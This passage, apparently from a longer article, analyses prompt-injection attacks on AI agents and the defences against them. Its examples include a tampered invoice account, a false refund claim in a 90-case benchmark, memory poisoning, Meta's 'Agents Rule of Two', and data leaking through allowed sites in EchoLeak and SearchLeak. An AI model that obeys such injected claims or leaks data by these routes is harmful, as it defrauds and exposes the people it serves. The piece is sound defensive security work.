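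The researchers had switched off CaMeL's policies on where data may go, and such a policy might have blocked the email. In their wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with a new version that passes untrusted data separately from instructions. Attacks rarely succeeded against CaMeL in each agent, but a company that relies on CaMeL for a guarantee would need to close the remaining gap.

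### The right payment to the wrong account

If an attacker changes the account number on an invoice that the employee has asked the assistant to pay, restricting which tools the assistant can use won't stop the payment, because the task requires the payment tool.

In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) published a 90-case benchmark of such attacks. They call these attacks task tampering because the attacker corrupts the job the user requested instead of adding another. In one case, an agent has to settle a buyer's complaint about a damaged item. The user tells it to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence contains a false claim that the right amount is $1,074.99.

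Zhang and colleagues define an injection by its source's authority, because an injected claim doesn't have to look like a command. A claim is an injection if its source is trying to influence a decision it has no right to make. For example, a buyer who is allowed to describe the damage has no right to set the refund.

They ran 1,433 attacks against five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5, with no defence and then with each of seven defences:

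| Defence | How it works | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT, filter only | Removes suspicious text | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT, complete | Also checks calls against a plan | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls by policy | 15.4% | 74.9% |
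| ARGUS | Requires evidence for each action | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| CaMeL | Tracks where values came from | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent barely helped, and DRIFT's plan added no protection beyond its filter. In a closer look at two of the models, these systems blocked at most 9.7% of the tampered calls. Every block came from checking the values in a call rather than which tool the agent had chosen.

The filter did best against text that told the agent what to do, and such text succeeded 2.4% of the time. False statements about the current situation, such as a wrong figure for the authorised refund total, succeeded 12.1% of the time, probably because they read like the evidence the agent was supposed to consider.

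CaMeL's result is less impressive than it looks because it completed few of the tasks, and an agent that seldom finishes a task gives an attacker little to tamper with. It probably completed so few because its rules required amounts and recipients to come from trusted fields, while many of the tasks needed values from other people's documents.

The success rates are useful for comparing defences but don't estimate the risk to a company. The researchers matched each attack to a task it could affect. Each request also stated which source should settle the disputed point, though real users often don't specify one.

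For the invoice, the harness should take the account number from the company's own supplier records and refuse any other. Someone then has to enter each new supplier by hand and confirm changes of account. This is slower, but it protects against forged invoices whether or not an AI system handles them.

### User confirmation

The email assistant could ask the employee before it sends anything. That would keep the salary file from being sent if she read the request and noticed the strange recipient. It would help less with the altered invoice, because she expects a payment and may not know the right account number. A request for approval should at least show the exact recipient, attachments and amount, and it has to come before the action, unlike Manus's warning.

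Costa and colleagues warn that frequent approval requests wear users down, which they call confirmation fatigue, and that attackers can persuade users to approve something harmful. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how many approvals an agent needs. Its agent, Prudentia, takes the security policies into account when planning. On AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES.

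This method interrupts the user less often partly because it asks her to approve data instead of actions. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, she can approve the email once and let the agent do all ten. The usual method would interrupt her ten times. But if she misses an injection in the email, her approval covers the injection too. She also needs to see exactly the text the model will receive, including anything the mail program normally hides.

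Kolluri and colleagues counted approval requests in runs without attacks and assumed that users would grant them. Their figures measure how often an agent interrupts users, but not how often users catch an attack.

### Controls on memory writes

None of these controls fully handles an instruction that the assistant saves for later, because the harness may treat the saved text as trusted. Chang and colleagues conclude that systems that track untrusted content also need to control what the assistant saves and how it reuses the saved text.

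In the email assistant, the harness could block the model from saving a memory while it is working with a stranger's email, unless the employee confirms the exact wording. If the supplier's email contained an instruction to copy all future invoices to an outside address, the employee would see that instruction before it took effect. The harness could also record each memory's source and apply that source's restrictions when the model loads the memory again.

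These controls don't stop an attack that finishes in the current session. A repair should still include a search of existing memories. The controls also make the assistant less convenient, since it would learn fewer preferences without asking. Under rules like those in FIDES, a single untrusted memory could block privileged actions in every session that loads it, so users would need an easy way to review and delete memories. The benchmarks described here don't test any of this, so the effects are hard to estimate.

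### Meta's "Agents Rule of Two"

Meta's rule combines several of these defences into a limit that a developer can check at the design stage. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside

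The rule builds on Willison's three conditions, but its last property also covers actions that don't send data anywhere, such as deleting a file. An agent that needs all three properties requires supervision, normally by a person who approves its actions.

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary Email-Bot. The developer can remove A by letting the bot read mail only from trusted senders, remove B by running it in a test environment without private data, or restrict C by letting it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Most people who want an email assistant want all three properties, so checking drafts is the realistic option, and the protection then depends on how carefully they check.

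The rule is simple enough to use in a design meeting, but an agent with only two of the properties can still be dangerous. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a repost of the article, describes a diagram that labels every overlap of two properties "Safe". An agent with A and C has no private data to leak, but an injection could still make it post abuse or submit false orders on public websites. An agent with B and C relies on its trusted sources, but an attacker may control a trusted colleague's account.

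Memory causes another difficulty because the rule applies to each session separately. An agent could read a malicious page in one session and save an instruction from it, then load that instruction in a later session where it has private data and can send messages. Each session would seem to comply unless the developer treated the stored memory as untrusted input.

Meta acknowledges some of the limits. The company writes in its article that the rule supplements least privilege but doesn't replace it, that users may approve a warning blindly, and that the rule doesn't cover less serious results such as misinformation in an answer. The word "safe" is therefore stronger than the article's own claims. The rule is more useful for finding designs that need more work than for proving that the others are secure.

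### How to verify a fix

Repeating the reported attack shows only whether the same text still works under the same conditions. An adapted version may still work even if the original fails. In the AutoDojo results, PIGuard blocked every static attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through more than a quarter of the adapted ones.

For the salary-file attack, the team should test versions that reword the instructions, move them to an attachment or a shared document, and split them between two messages. It should also test other routes to the same harm, such as a calendar invitation that carries the data to an outside guest. Some tests should change a value in a task the user requested, because tests that only add new tasks would miss the wrong-account problem.

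If the repair is a rule in the harness, an engineer can test it by submitting forbidden tool calls directly, as in triage. A rule meant to refuse every outside recipient fails if it lets one through. If the repair is a classifier or more training, the team can only measure how often attacks succeed, and should report how many different attacks it tried and how much they adapted to the defense.

Automatic scores also need checking. AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with its policies on, but Costa and colleagues inspected the results and counted none as real. In some of their tests, the benchmark recorded a success even though the policy had blocked the tool call.

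The team also has to test the fix on ordinary tasks, since an assistant that refuses everything will pass any security test. The most informative tasks are legitimate requests that resemble attacks, such as a supplier asking for a document that the employee wants the assistant to send. If the fix blocks such requests, users may turn it off or move the work to a tool with fewer controls.

The company should rerun all these tests whenever it adds a tool or the vendor changes the model. A new model may follow text that the old one ignored, and a new tool can reopen a route that a fix had closed. Between tests, the company can check the logs for repeated failed tool calls. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an attack, so these failures may reveal one before it succeeds.

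### Did Microsoft's repairs reach the cause?

After EchoLeak, Microsoft began stripping certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content, according to Reddy and Gujral. It also reportedly added the options to keep outside communications away from Copilot. These options do more than block the reported email, because they can remove untrusted content from the prompt regardless of what it contains. But they protect only the companies and contexts that use them.

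About a year later, SearchLeak got around both changes because the attacker's text arrived in a link the victim clicked. The data then left through Bing, much as it had left through Teams in EchoLeak. By the finders' accounts, Microsoft had closed the path through Teams, but Bing, which was on the same list of allowed sites, could still forward data to an outsider. The sequence doesn't show whether Microsoft checked its other services and missed Bing, or fixed only the one in the report.

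The two attacks on Copilot Personal, Reprompt and CoSnitch, are weaker evidence. Both used a prefilled prompt and Copilot's own web requests, which suggests a shared cause. But Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025, before it published Reprompt, so CoSnitch doesn't show that a finished repair failed.

It is fair to criticize Microsoft over the list of allowed sites, because checking it for services like the one in Teams is ordinary web security work and needs no change to the model. It would be unfair to blame Microsoft for not removing the underlying weakness, since nobody knows how to do that.
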